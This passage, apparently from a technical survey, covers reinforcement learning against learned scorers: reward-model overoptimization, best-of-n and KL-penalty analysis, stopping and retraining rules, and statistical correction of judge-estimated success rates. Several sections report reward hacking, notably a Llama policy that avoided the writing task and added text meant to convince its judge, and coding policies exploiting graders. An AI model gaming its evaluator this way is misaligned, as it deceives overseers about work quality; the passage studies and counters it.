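|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 81.3 | 80.0 | 75.1 | 85.0 |
| R-Zero | 78.9 | 78.5 | 75.0 | 80.5 |
| Absolute Zero | 75.6 | 74.0 | 71.1 | 72.0 |

This is the strongest evidence for any of the three methods, although each prompt had only one reader, so the level of agreement between readers is unknown. GPT-4o's totals are close to the readers', but its errors favour SpyRL. When GPT-4o picked the SpyRL story, readers agreed 91.0% of the time, and when readers picked the SpyRL story, GPT-4o agreed 93.8% of the time. If readers preferred SpyRL in 80% of comparisons, GPT-4o picked SpyRL in about 37% of the comparisons where readers did not.

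A policy trained on rubric marks from GPT-4o did about as well as SpyRL, which won 48% to 49% of comparisons between the two. GPT-4o also judged these comparisons, which may have favoured the policy trained on its marks, and no human readers checked the result. SpyRL's advantage here is its lower cost, since the rubric marking added about $900.

### Winning over the evaluation judge

Blind readers are important because a policy can learn to mislead a judge that took no part in its training. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, the large model that scored the trained policies, gpt-oss-120b, had also labelled the data used to train the small judges that supplied the reward.

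On recorded answers, the small judges agreed with the large model almost equally well. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, a judge that gave marks directly reached 87.8, or 89.7 with a rubric for each prompt. A judge that had learned to imitate the large model's reasoning reached 89.3. When policies were trained with direct judges, their marks from the large model eventually fell, with or without rubrics. Policies trained with the reasoning judge earned high marks from both that judge and the large model.

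One of these policies, a Llama-3.1-8B model trained with an even smaller reasoning judge, was then tested on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark. GPT-4.1, which had no role in the training, preferred the policy's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash 89.6% of the time, which put the policy ahead of DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5. A version trained with pairwise comparisons reached 90.8%.

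When the researchers read the policy's answers, they found that its writing had not improved. It consistently avoided the task and added text meant to convince the judge that the answer deserved a high mark. Rewriting the large judge's instructions to warn against this did not solve the problem. Scores from the large model rose sharply only after 700 to 1,000 steps, so a short trial would have missed the behaviour. Two Qwen policies trained in the same way did not do as well on the public benchmark.

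The multiple-choice scores above also came from a model judge, so they are weak evidence of good writing until someone reads the texts. However, there is no sign that those models behaved in this way.

### Loss of variety

Even a reward that perfectly estimates readers' average preference can train a model to write monotonous stories. Suppose stories with a twist ending score 0.62 on average and stories with a quiet ending score 0.60. The policy with the highest expected reward writes a twist every time, although readers like the two endings almost equally.

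A KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the original model, limits this effect. Without GRPO's normalization, the best policy under the penalty is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y) / β)

where π₀(y) is the original probability of story y, r(y) is its reward and β is the weight of the penalty. If both endings are equally common at first and β is 0.02, training raises the share of twists to 73%. If β is 0.001, the weight that Wang and colleagues used for SpyRL, quiet endings all but disappear.

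Normalization magnifies small differences in score. In a group of seven stories with twists and one with a quiet ending, the quiet story gets an advantage of −2.65 and each of the others gets +0.38. These advantages would be the same if the difference in score were 0.2 instead of 0.02. The update therefore strongly discourages the only story without a twist.

A scorer's tastes can further narrow the range of stories a policy writes. Fein and colleagues found that the popular stories in their data more often had witty dialogue or drew attention to their own storytelling, and less often had long passages of world-building. A policy trained on those preferences might add witty dialogue and commentary on its own storytelling to every story. In SpyRL, voters are told that players with the full prompt tend to converge on its theme, so they might suspect a player who interprets the prompt in an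 original way.

Jiang and colleagues tested whether their keyword reward reduced variety. They sampled five answers to each prompt and calculated Self-BLEU, which measures how much wording the answers share. The score was 24.0 with their reward, almost the same as with a learned reward model (23.9) or for the standard instruction-tuned model (23.7). But the prompts were general instructions, not specifically creative writing tasks, and five stories with the same plot in different words would still score as varied.

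None of the methods above rewards variety directly. Variety is a property of a set of stories, so a diversity bonus has to compare the drafts in a group rather than score each one alone. Suppose we add to each draft's reward 0.05 times the share of other drafts with a different ending. In the group of eight, the quiet story then gets 0.65 and each twist gets about 0.63, so quiet endings become more common. In a large group, the two endings get equal rewards when about 30% of the stories end quietly. If the multiplier were 0.02 or less instead of 0.05, twists would still take over.

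In the games that Huang and colleagues studied, a reward for novelty helped agents explore, and the game's exact reward confirmed which discoveries were useful. Stories have no exact reward. A policy could collect a diversity bonus by changing names and settings while keeping the plot, or by writing something strange and bad. Giving the bonus only to drafts above a quality cutoff would reduce the bad writing, but catching the reused plots requires a scorer that can detect when two stories are essentially the same. People also find this hard to judge, and in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* they agreed much less about diversity than about quality.

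## Deciding how long to train against a learned score

A yes-or-no scorer gives every accepted answer the same reward, but preference models and many other learned scorers grade outputs on a scale, and training favours the outputs with the highest scores. An output can score high because it is good or because the scorer made an error in its favour, so training also favours outputs that benefit from errors. The longer training runs, the more of these errors it can reinforce.

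### Picking the best of 16

*Best-of-n sampling* shows the effect without any training. A policy writes n outputs, and the scorer picks the one with the highest score. Let the score be S = R + ε, where R is true quality and ε is the error, and suppose that the two are independent and follow normal distributions with mean 0. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected quality of an output with score s:

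E[R | S = s] = s · Var(R) / (Var(R) + Var(ε))

If quality and error each have variance 1, the expected quality is half the score.

The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.77, which is the gain in quality with a perfect scorer. The noisy scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the highest of 16 scores averages 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50. On average, half of this (1.25) is quality and half is error.

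With 1,000 outputs, the highest-scoring one has an average score of 4.58 and an average true quality of 2.29. Selecting from more outputs still improves quality, but the score now exceeds true quality by 2.29 instead of 1.25.

### Rare errors that are very large

Now suppose the scorer is perfect except for a bug that gives one output in 1,000 a score of 100, whatever its quality. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 outputs gains 1.74, almost as much as before, and picking from 100 gains 2.27. But a group of 1,000 usually includes at least one output with the bug, and the gain falls to 1.19. With 5,000 outputs, the gain is almost zero. In a test with groups of 16, fewer than 2% of the groups would include an output with the bug.

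In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) worked out how the long-run result depends on the *tail* of the error distribution, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. They assume true quality has an upper and a lower limit. For the first three rows, they also assume the error is independent of quality.

| Error | True quality of the pick as n grows |
|---|---|
| Normal | Keeps rising towards the best possible |
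| Laplace, with an exponential tail | Levels off below the best possible |
| Student's t, with a heavy tail | Eventually returns to the average of a random pick |
| Normal, but largest for bad outputs | Can end below the average of a random pick |

The failure in the last row can happen without extreme errors. If bad outputs have the most variable scores, the very highest scores go mostly to bad outputs that were overrated by chance. In one simulation, a scorer failed this way even though it ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly.

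*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives a rough formula for the n at which lucky wrong answers catch up with right ones. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w, then

n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

This applies when right answers score higher on average but wrong answers' scores vary more. Suppose the means differ by 1 and the standard deviation of right answers' scores, σ_c, is 1. The turning point is at about 7 outputs if the standard deviation for wrong answers, σ_w, is 1.5, and at about 3,000 if σ_w is 1.25. A small change in the spread of wrong answers' scores can therefore move the turning point a long way, and average accuracy gives little idea of that spread.

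### What a KL penalty can limit

The usual safeguard in training is the KL penalty, which is based on the *KL divergence* of the new policy π from the original policy π₀. This divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the new policy's outputs y, measured in nats.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that this safeguard can fail when scores have a *heavy tail*, meaning that the chance of a score above t falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose that the original policy scores above t with probability 1/t³. A new policy behaves the same way 99% of the time, but in the other 1% it produces outputs that score above 1,000. This raises the average score by more than 10 points at a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. If the new policy instead scores above a million once in 100,000 attempts, the average rises just as much at a divergence of 0.0003 nats.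 With an exponential tail, e^(−t), either change would require a divergence of about 10 nats.

The theorem assumes a heavy-tailed score with a finite mean and a setting like text generation, where the reward depends only on the finished output. It doesn't require the error to be independent of quality. If quality has a light tail, it cannot rise much at such a small divergence, so nearly all the extra reward is error. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

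They also proved that if quality and error are independent, both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit, then loosening the penalty raises true quality without limit.

The negative result shows that bad policies with high rewards and low divergence exist, but training may never find them, because an output that the original policy produces once in a billion billion attempts is unlikely to turn up. A reward with an upper limit, such as a rubric score between 0 and 1, rules out this failure but not other kinds of exploitation. The "python" error caused a collapse even though the only rewards were 0 and 1.

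Best-of-n sampling can make any output at most n times as likely as before, whereas the policy in the example makes its rare outputs ten million times as likely. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) accordingly finds that best-of-n avoids the severe form of the problem for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. Best-of-n can still lose everything it gained, as Gui and colleagues' table shows.

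Kwa and colleagues found evidence that the scores from Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, are light-tailed. Its scores for 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal. They then searched for token sequences with extreme scores. Using the highest-scoring sequence in 1% of outputs would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence from the original model and raise the average score by only about 0.03. However, they could not search every possible text, and light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed too.

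Light-tailed errors can still ruin selection if they depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues think this dependence explains why true quality fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

### The overoptimization curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues wanted to track true quality throughout optimization, but that would have required too many human judgments. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the *gold scorer*, in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained scorers with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels. Then they optimized policies against the smaller scorers and recorded the gold score.

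The gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β · log d)

The coefficients α and β determine the early gain and how fast it erodes, respectively. Gao and colleagues link the shortfall in α to ordinary noise, as in the best-of-16 example, and β mostly to outputs unlike any in the scorer's training data. They chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

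The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, d is 2 and the peak is at 4 nats. The divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so 4 nats corresponds to choosing from about 150 outputs. If β falls to 0.20, the peak moves to 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 outputs.

Larger scorers had a smaller β, which put the peak later and higher. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Scorers trained on fewer did little better than chance. Training a scorer on four times as many different comparisons improved the gold score, but showing it the same data four times did not. Policy size hardly mattered, and policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence.

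One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 answers, a small scorer picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From 100 answers, it picked one about tornadoes, with a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000, it picked one about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The gold scorer is itself a model that makes mistakes, so the experiment measured the gap between two models, not between a model and people.

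### What later work confirmed and revised

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, even though they use no separate scorer.

Gao and colleagues had no clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their model, the gain in true quality is at most

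σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the KL limit, M is the number of comparisons used to train the scorer, and p is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the bound. Once K exceeds the logarithm, extra divergence can't raise it further and only adds risk. Ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats. Going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the bound by about 10% if p is 1.

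They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold scorer and up to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score grew with √(log M), and the fit was still good when noise reversed a third of the labels. For the smallest scorer, log M fitted almost as well, so the slow growth is more certain than its exact shape. They used best-of-n and a reweighting of recorded responses that imitates training with a KL penalty. They have not yet tested the rule with human preferences or an actual training run.

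Real scorers fail less often at modest levels of selection than you might expect from Gao and colleagues' curves. Gui and colleagues tested 13 learned reward models on five tasks with known answers, using 32 responses per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all in programming, responses in the top eighth of scores were right less often than average. Choosing the program that one model, InternLM2-7B, scored highest out of 32 lowered the share of correct programs by 17.1 percentage points compared with choosing at random. But choosing the top-scoring response out of 32 corresponds to a KL divergence of only 2.5 nats from the original model, and reinforcement learning often goes much further.

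### Accurate scorers that teach slowly

A scorer can rank every output correctly and still be a poor reward. Suppose it gives 0.500 to a bad answer, 0.501 to a decent one and 0.900 to a brilliant one that the policy almost never writes. Best-of-n would still pick the best answer sampled, because it uses only the ranking. Policy-gradient training also uses the size of the differences, which are tiny between the answers the policy usually writes.

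*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) relates training time to *reward variance*, the variance of the scores that a policy's own outputs receive. It proves that the time needed for a given improvement has a lower bound inversely proportional to the cube root of this variance. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the bound is 10 times higher, however accurate the scorer is.

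They then trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters on several scorers, using another reward model as the ground truth. Five scorers differed in how much of their training data came from the policy's own outputs. They made a sixth from the true reward by shrinking the differences between outputs' scores without changing their order. The table shows three of these scorers and the true reward.

| Scorer | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on other outputs |
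|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained only on other outputs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True order, small differences | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The scorer that ranked outputs correctly but gave them similar scores improved the policy more slowly than less accurate scorers did. For the first two epochs, training against one learned scorer worked better than training against the true reward. Across only a handful of scorers, the variance of the scores correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one epoch, and an average of variance and accuracy correlated at 0.94.

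A reward model with high variance still needs to be accurate. Among four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score, but its inaccuracy kept this from producing a larger rise in true reward. As training continues, true reward levels off before the learned score does and may then fall, so accuracy matters most in long runs, while variance matters most in short ones.

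A scorer can also separate one policy's outputs well and another's poorly, so the best scorer depends on the policy. A public benchmark would have rated the second scorer in the table higher than the first. It is safer to test candidate scorers on outputs from the policy they will train, and to check both the ranking and the spread of the scores.

GRPO's normalization cancels a uniform shrinkage of the scores, but it also magnifies any errors that remain when the outputs are nearly tied.

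### Setting a KL limit

A designer can find a reasonable limit with a pilot run by saving checkpoints, having a trusted scorer or people rate each one, and plotting the ratings against the KL divergence. The limit then goes at or slightly before the point where the ratings peak. If the next scorer is trained on ten times as much data, Aouad and colleagues' rule suggests raising the limit by only a couple of nats.

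The KL limit should come from runs that use the same training method. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a peak at 6 nats with one method is little help in predicting where the peak will be with the other.

A KL penalty does not improve the scorer. In Gao and colleagues' runs, a heavier penalty acted like stopping earlier and did not change the gold score at a given divergence. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a last-resort hedge and notes that some recent large training runs work without one, including runs with rule-based rewards.

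A heavy KL penalty also blocks useful learning. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports coding experiments in which an unrestrained model exploited its grader in up to half of its attempts. A stronger KL penalty suppressed the exploitation, but accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that penalizing large gradients usually worked better than a KL penalty, especially with weak reward models. With the strongest reward model, periodically resetting the KL penalty's reference model worked slightly better than penalizing gradients.

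### When to stop

The training reward cannot show when to stop, because training favors outputs that the reward overrates. In the best-of-16 example, the winner's score of 2.50 is twice its true quality. A second scorer with independent errors would give the same output its true value of 1.25 on average. If the two scorers' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the second scorer would average 1.88. The stopping signal therefore has to come from something that the policy was not trained on and that makes different mistakes. A second model trained on the same comparisons may share too many of the first model's errors.

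*EvalStop* (2026) compares three kinds of stopping rule.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Separate evaluation score | 98.3% of the runs it stopped were exploiting the reward; it stopped 1.5% of healthy runs |
| Training loss stops improving | Caught 38.3% of exploiting runs; stopped 24.7% of healthy runs |
| Fixed point in training | Stopped 64.5% of healthy runs |

The training loss is a poor guide because it levels off at a similar point in both kinds of run.

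A designer also cannot decide when to stop training from the policy's early behaviour alone. *SimHack* (2026) found that a policy that often exploited its reward before training could take much longer to be dominated by the exploit than one that rarely did. For the same starting policy, the exploit also took over at very different times under different training settings. A stopping point from a pilot run is therefore only a guess for a run with other settings, and the evaluation has to continue throughout training.

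The evaluation score is noisy too. With 300 yes-or-no judgments per checkpoint and a success rate near 50%, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, so a two-point drop could easily be noise. A practical rule is to wait for a decline across several checkpoints and then return to the best earlier one. Using the same prompts each time reduces the noise. For rubric training, the self-internalization gap is a signal that takes less work to measure, though it still needs an occasional check by a panel or people.

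For best-of-n, the audit can focus on the top-scoring responses. Gui and colleagues labelled those responses for half of the prompts and lowered n where they were worse than average. On the other half of the prompts, the lower n raised the share of correct answers by 9.2 percentage points in the six bad combinations and by 0.9 points across all 65. Low ranking accuracy predicted the failures about as well as the audit did.

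### When to retrain the scorer

When the training reward keeps rising but the trusted score stalls, the designer can stop training, or collect new labels on the policy's current outputs and retrain the scorer. Gao and colleagues predicted that splitting a run into k rounds, each with a new scorer, would add β · d · log k to the final gold score. Going from one round to two adds 0.69 · β · d, while going from three to four adds 0.29 · β · d. The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round.

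*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested retraining the scorer over four rounds. The policy had 410 million parameters, the main scorers had 70 million, and a 7-billion-parameter gold scorer labelled new pairs of outputs for 1,000 instructions in each round. With the first scorer, the gold score dropped below zero once the divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at high divergence, although a little overoptimization remained. The gains shrank over the rounds, as Gao and colleagues' formula suggests, and most methods improved little after the third.

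Training each new scorer on the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Using only the newest data, or a mixed sample of the same size, helped less, so part of the advantage comes from having more data. Razin and colleagues similarly found that data from the policy's own outputs increased reward variance and accuracy on those outputs, but a scorer trained only on that data became worse at judging other outputs.

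Wolf and colleagues got the most reliable results by restarting every round from the model as it was before reinforcement learning. When they continued from the latest policy instead, it failed to recover after a second round of overoptimization, even with a new scorer. The designer should therefore keep the original model and begin retraining before the trusted score has fallen far.

A lighter option is to correct the reward during training. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a separate language model regularly checks a sample of new outputs for reward hacking and proposes penalties for what it finds. The system later drops penalties that the policy no longer triggers. This method needs no new preference labels, but it can only penalize reward hacking that the separate model detects.

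A repaired reward can fail again under longer training. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) used repaired rewards to train new policies from scratch. The policies worked well in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and glucose monitoring, but performance on the glucose task got worse when training ran for many more steps than the repair had used. The paper recommends training a new policy for the same number of steps as the repair used. Anyone who wants to train for longer should first collect labels on outputs from the additional steps.

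## Measuring and reporting an estimated success rate

If a learned scorer is used to estimate a trained policy's success rate, the reported figure depends on the scorer's cutoff and errors as well as the policy's behaviour.

### How MineDojo turned scores into successes

MineCLIP scores every step, but calculating a success rate requires judging each episode a success or a failure. Fan and colleagues averaged the scores over each episode. To find a cutoff for each creative task, they applied *K-means clustering* to the averages from the 200 recordings that people had labelled. The algorithm divides the averages into a low group and a high group, so that each is closer to its own group's mean than to the other's. The cutoff is halfway between the two means. If the low group averaged 0.10 and the high group 0.50, an episode would count as a success if it averaged more than 0.30.

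The clustering doesn't use the human labels, which served only to test the result. But it needs plenty of both successes and failures. If only 5 of the 200 recordings were successes, the algorithm might put the cutoff in the middle of the failures.

An average can also favour agents that spend a long time near the goal. Fan and colleagues don't say whether they averaged DIRECT or DELTA rewards. If they used DIRECT, an agent that stared at a portal for a whole episode could pass, while one that found it at the last moment and walked through could fail.

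They measured agreement with people by the *F1 score*:

F1 = 2a / (2a + b + c)

Here a is the number of successes that the scorer accepts, b the number of failures it accepts, and c the number of successes it rejects. For five more complex tasks, they labelled 50 YouTube clips per task and tested the scorers on these clips and a set of negative examples. The table gives F1 multiplied by 100.

| Task | MineCLIP, attention | MineCLIP, averaging | Original CLIP |
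|---|---|---|---|
| Find Nether Portal | 98.7 | 100.0 | 48.7 |
| Find Ocean | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.4 |
| Dig Hole | 99.4 | 100.0 | 80.6 |
| Lay Carpet | 97.4 | 98.4 | 54.1 |
| Build a farm (YouTube) | 78.7 | 73.4 | 62.5 |
| Build a fence (YouTube) | 91.4 | 83.1 | 24.5 |
| Build a house (YouTube) | 63.7 | 37.4 | 52.9 |
| Ride a minecart (YouTube) | 95.9 | 96.9 | 70.0 |
| Build a swimming pool (YouTube) | 85.0 | 94.7 | 71.7 |

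MineCLIP almost always agreed with people on the four tasks used for training, but it agreed with them much less often on houses. The house clips also show human players, whose buildings probably look more like houses than a partly trained agent's do.

### What an F1 score hides

F1 doesn't count the failures that a scorer correctly rejects, so a scorer that accepts everything can still get a respectable value. With equal numbers of successes and failures, it gets 66.7, which would beat MineCLIP's 63.7 for houses if the negative set also had 50 clips. MineCLIP's verdicts could still be useful, because a scorer that accepted just under half of the houses and nothing else would get about the same F1.

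F1 also doesn't show whether a scorer tends to accept failures or reject successes. One scorer might accept every success and half of the failures, and another might accept two thirds of the successes and no failures. Both have an F1 of 80 on a balanced set. If an agent truly succeeds 40% of the time, the first scorer would give a measured rate of 70% and the second 27%.

F1 also changes with the mix of successes and failures. The scorer in the 100-episode example, with a false positive rate of 0.20 and a false negative rate of 0.10, would have an F1 of 86 on a balanced set. If only a tenth of the episodes were successes, its F1 would be 49.

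Reporting the underlying counts would avoid all of these problems and help readers check the figures. With exactly 100 successes and 100 failures, one mistake gives an F1 of 99.5 and two give about 99.0, so the 99.4 for digging holes must come from different counts or from an average.

### When the reward model is also the judge

The attention version of MineCLIP both rewarded and judged the main agents on the creative tasks, so an agent that learned to exploit MineCLIP's errors would also have received a better reported result. The high F1 scores only partly address this concern, because they were measured on a fixed set of recordings. Fan and colleagues do not say which policies produced those recordings, and a policy can learn to produce kinds of episodes that the set does not contain.

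There is some evidence against a large bias. On three of the four tasks, the attention version estimated higher success rates for agents trained with the averaging version than for agents trained with the attention version itself. But both versions were trained on the same videos, so they could make the same mistakes. A human check of the final agents' episodes would have been more convincing.

Good agreement on recordings also did not guarantee a useful reward. The original CLIP reached an F1 of 98.4 for finding an ocean, but agents trained on its scores had a measured success rate of 9.9%. For finding a portal, its F1 was 48.7 and the agents' measured success rate was 26.3%. An ocean is easy to recognise in a finished episode because it fills the screen, but an agent that has not found one needs a score that helps it choose a direction.

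These training results are very noisy. Across three seeds, the ocean figure was 9.9 ± 14.1 for CLIP and 33.4 ± 45.6 for MineCLIP's attention version. One run at 30% and two at zero would give the CLIP figure. The results show that a high F1 can accompany poor training, but they can't establish how much worse CLIP was as a reward.

### Success rates that depend on the cutoff

Jiang and colleagues wanted to compare their CLIP4MC reward with MineCLIP on "dig a hole", but Fan and colleagues had not published the cutoffs they used to count an episode as a success. Jiang and colleagues trained one agent with each reward, ran each agent for 100 episodes, and used the released MineCLIP to calculate each episode's average reward per step. Then they plotted the success rate at every possible cutoff.

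The MineCLIP agent had the higher average score, as expected when MineCLIP is also used to compute the scores. The CLIP4MC agent scored well above an agent acting at random. At cutoffs that about 90% of the MineCLIP agent's episodes passed, the two trained agents had similar pass rates. Fan and colleagues had reported a 91.6% success rate for the MineCLIP agent, so Jiang and colleagues inferred that the CLIP4MC agent's success rate would also have been high.

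The cutoff in this inference comes from another agent's published result, and a lenient cutoff partly explains a small gap in success rates. Suppose two agents' episode scores follow normal distributions with means of 0.50 and 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.10. With a cutoff of 0.25, their success rates are 99% and 98%. With a cutoff of 0.50, they are 50% and 31%.

Scores that are accurate on average can still give the wrong success rate. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) adjusted language model judges' scores to match workers' average ratings, then counted outputs with an adjusted score of at least 7 as acceptable. The share of acceptable outputs was off by a median of 10.7 percentage points. Predicted averages vary less than individual ratings. If 100 outputs all have a predicted rating of 6.8, none passes a cutoff of 7, although people might have given 45 of them a 7 or higher.

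When the researchers instead adjusted the judges to predict the probability of a rating of at least 7, the overall error fell to 0.1 points or less, but a constant prediction made without a judge did about as well. An accurate overall rate therefore doesn't show that a scorer can distinguish good outputs from bad ones.

### Correcting a measured rate

As with GRPO's mean reward, a true success rate of s gives an average measured rate of

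m = FPR + J · s

where FPR is the false positive rate. With the example's scorer, true rates of 40% and 60% give measured rates of 48% and 62%. A real improvement of 20 points looks like one of 14. The two rates are equal only when s = FPR / (FPR + FNR), which is 67% for this scorer. Below that point the measured rate is too high, and above it, too low.

Solving for s gives the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

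s = (m − FPR) / J

A measured rate of 48% is corrected to (0.48 − 0.20)/0.70 = 40%, the true rate. But the correction works only if the error rates hold for the policy being measured. Suppose training raises the false positive rate to 0.50 while true success stays at 40%. The measured rate is then 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.50 = 66%. With the old error rates, the correction gives (0.66 − 0.20)/0.70, or about 66%. With the new rates, J is 0.40 and the correction gives (0.66 − 0.50)/0.40 = 40%.

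The error rates come from a limited number of human labels, so they are uncertain too. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance of the corrected rate:

Var(s) = [m(1 − m)/n + (1 − s)² · FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀ + s² · FNR(1 − FNR)/n₁] / J²

Here n is the number of episodes that only the scorer has judged, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of human-labelled failures and successes. Suppose people label 200 randomly chosen episodes and find 80 successes and 120 failures. The scorer accepts 72 of the successes and 24 of the failures, and it accepts 480 of 1,000 other episodes. The corrected rate is 40%, with a 95% interval of about 32% to 48%. Ignoring the scorer's errors would give a rate of 48% with an interval of 45% to 51%, which excludes the corrected rate.

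Running an unlimited number of episodes through the scorer would only reduce the margin from 8.4 to 7.2 points, because the rest of the uncertainty comes from the human labels. Lee and colleagues also adjust the counts slightly to make the interval more reliable for small samples. In their simulations with 1,000 test items and 200 labels, the adjusted interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while the uncorrected one almost never did.

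With too few labels, the correction can produce impossible rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied it to a set with three labelled examples of one class, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

### Combining a few human labels with many verdicts

The 200 human labels in the example also give a direct estimate of the success rate, 40% with a margin of 6.8 points. That margin is narrower than the 8.4 points from the Rogan–Gladen correction, even though the correction also uses the scorer's 1,000 extra verdicts.

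Scorers are often too inaccurate for the correction to beat direct human scoring. Lee and colleagues' formulas imply that a scorer with equal error rates needs a J of at least 0.71 for this, even with unlimited verdicts and a true rate of 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers, was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

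Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, had eight models judge one another's answers to multiple-choice questions. The correction needed fewer human labels than direct checking in only 6 of 56 pairs on MMLU-Pro, a set of text questions, and in none on MMMU-Pro, which includes images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers with 84% accuracy, but correcting its verdicts would have taken four times as many labels as checking GPT-5.5 directly. Most of GPT-5.5's answers were right, so a judge could have high accuracy while recognising few of the wrong ones.

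*Prediction-powered inference* makes better use of the same data. It uses the labelled episodes to measure the difference between the scorer's pass rate and the human pass rate, then subtracts that difference from the scorer's pass rate on the other episodes. In the example, the scorer passes 96 of the 200 labelled episodes and people pass 80, so the scorer's rate is 8 percentage points too high. The scorer passes 48% of the other episodes, so the corrected estimate is 40%.

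A refined version, PPI++, adjusts how much the scorer counts:

estimate = human rate + λ · (scorer's rate on unlabelled episodes − scorer's rate on labelled ones)

The estimate uses only the human labels when λ = 0 and is the ordinary version when λ = 1. The best value of λ depends on how closely the scorer's scores follow people's verdicts and on how many extra episodes it has scored. In the example, the best value is about 0.56.

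Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference has a lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction. For yes-or-no verdicts, PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any method can be without further assumptions. Their formulas give these margins for the example:

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
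|---|---|---|
| Scorer alone, 1,000 episodes | 48% | ±3.1 points, around the wrong value |
| 200 human labels alone | 40% | ±6.8 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 40% | ±8.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 40% | ±6.3 points |
| PPI++ | 40% | ±5.3 points |

The PPI++ estimate is as precise as one from about 330 human labels alone. If each recording lasts a minute, the scorer saves about two hours of watching.

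Gains in practice are similar or smaller. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) tested a judge whose overall rate was about 13 points off and obtained valid intervals 16% to 20% narrower than those from human labels alone. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* found no consistent gain, and its combined intervals were wider at every number of labels it tried.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, suggests as a rule of thumb that a scorer is worth using if the squared correlation between its verdicts and people's is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The squared correlation for the example's scorer is 0.47. Arawjo's software does not report statistics when there are fewer than 15 human labels.

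The correction is still needed when agreement with people is high. In Arawjo's simulations with numerical scores, uncorrected tests were most likely to find nonexistent differences when agreement was "almost perfect" by many common measures. This is probably because a small, consistent bias is easier to detect when there is little random noise.

### Comparing policies before and after training

A team that has labelled one policy's episodes may want to reuse those labels for the next policy. Suppose the labels come from the agent that succeeds 40% of the time, and training raises its true rate to 60% without changing the scorer's error rates. The measured rate is then 62%. The Rogan–Gladen correction recovers the true 60%. Prediction-powered inference gives 54%, because it still subtracts the 8 points by which the scorer overestimated the old policy's rate, although the overestimate is now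 only 2 points. Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction for this reason.

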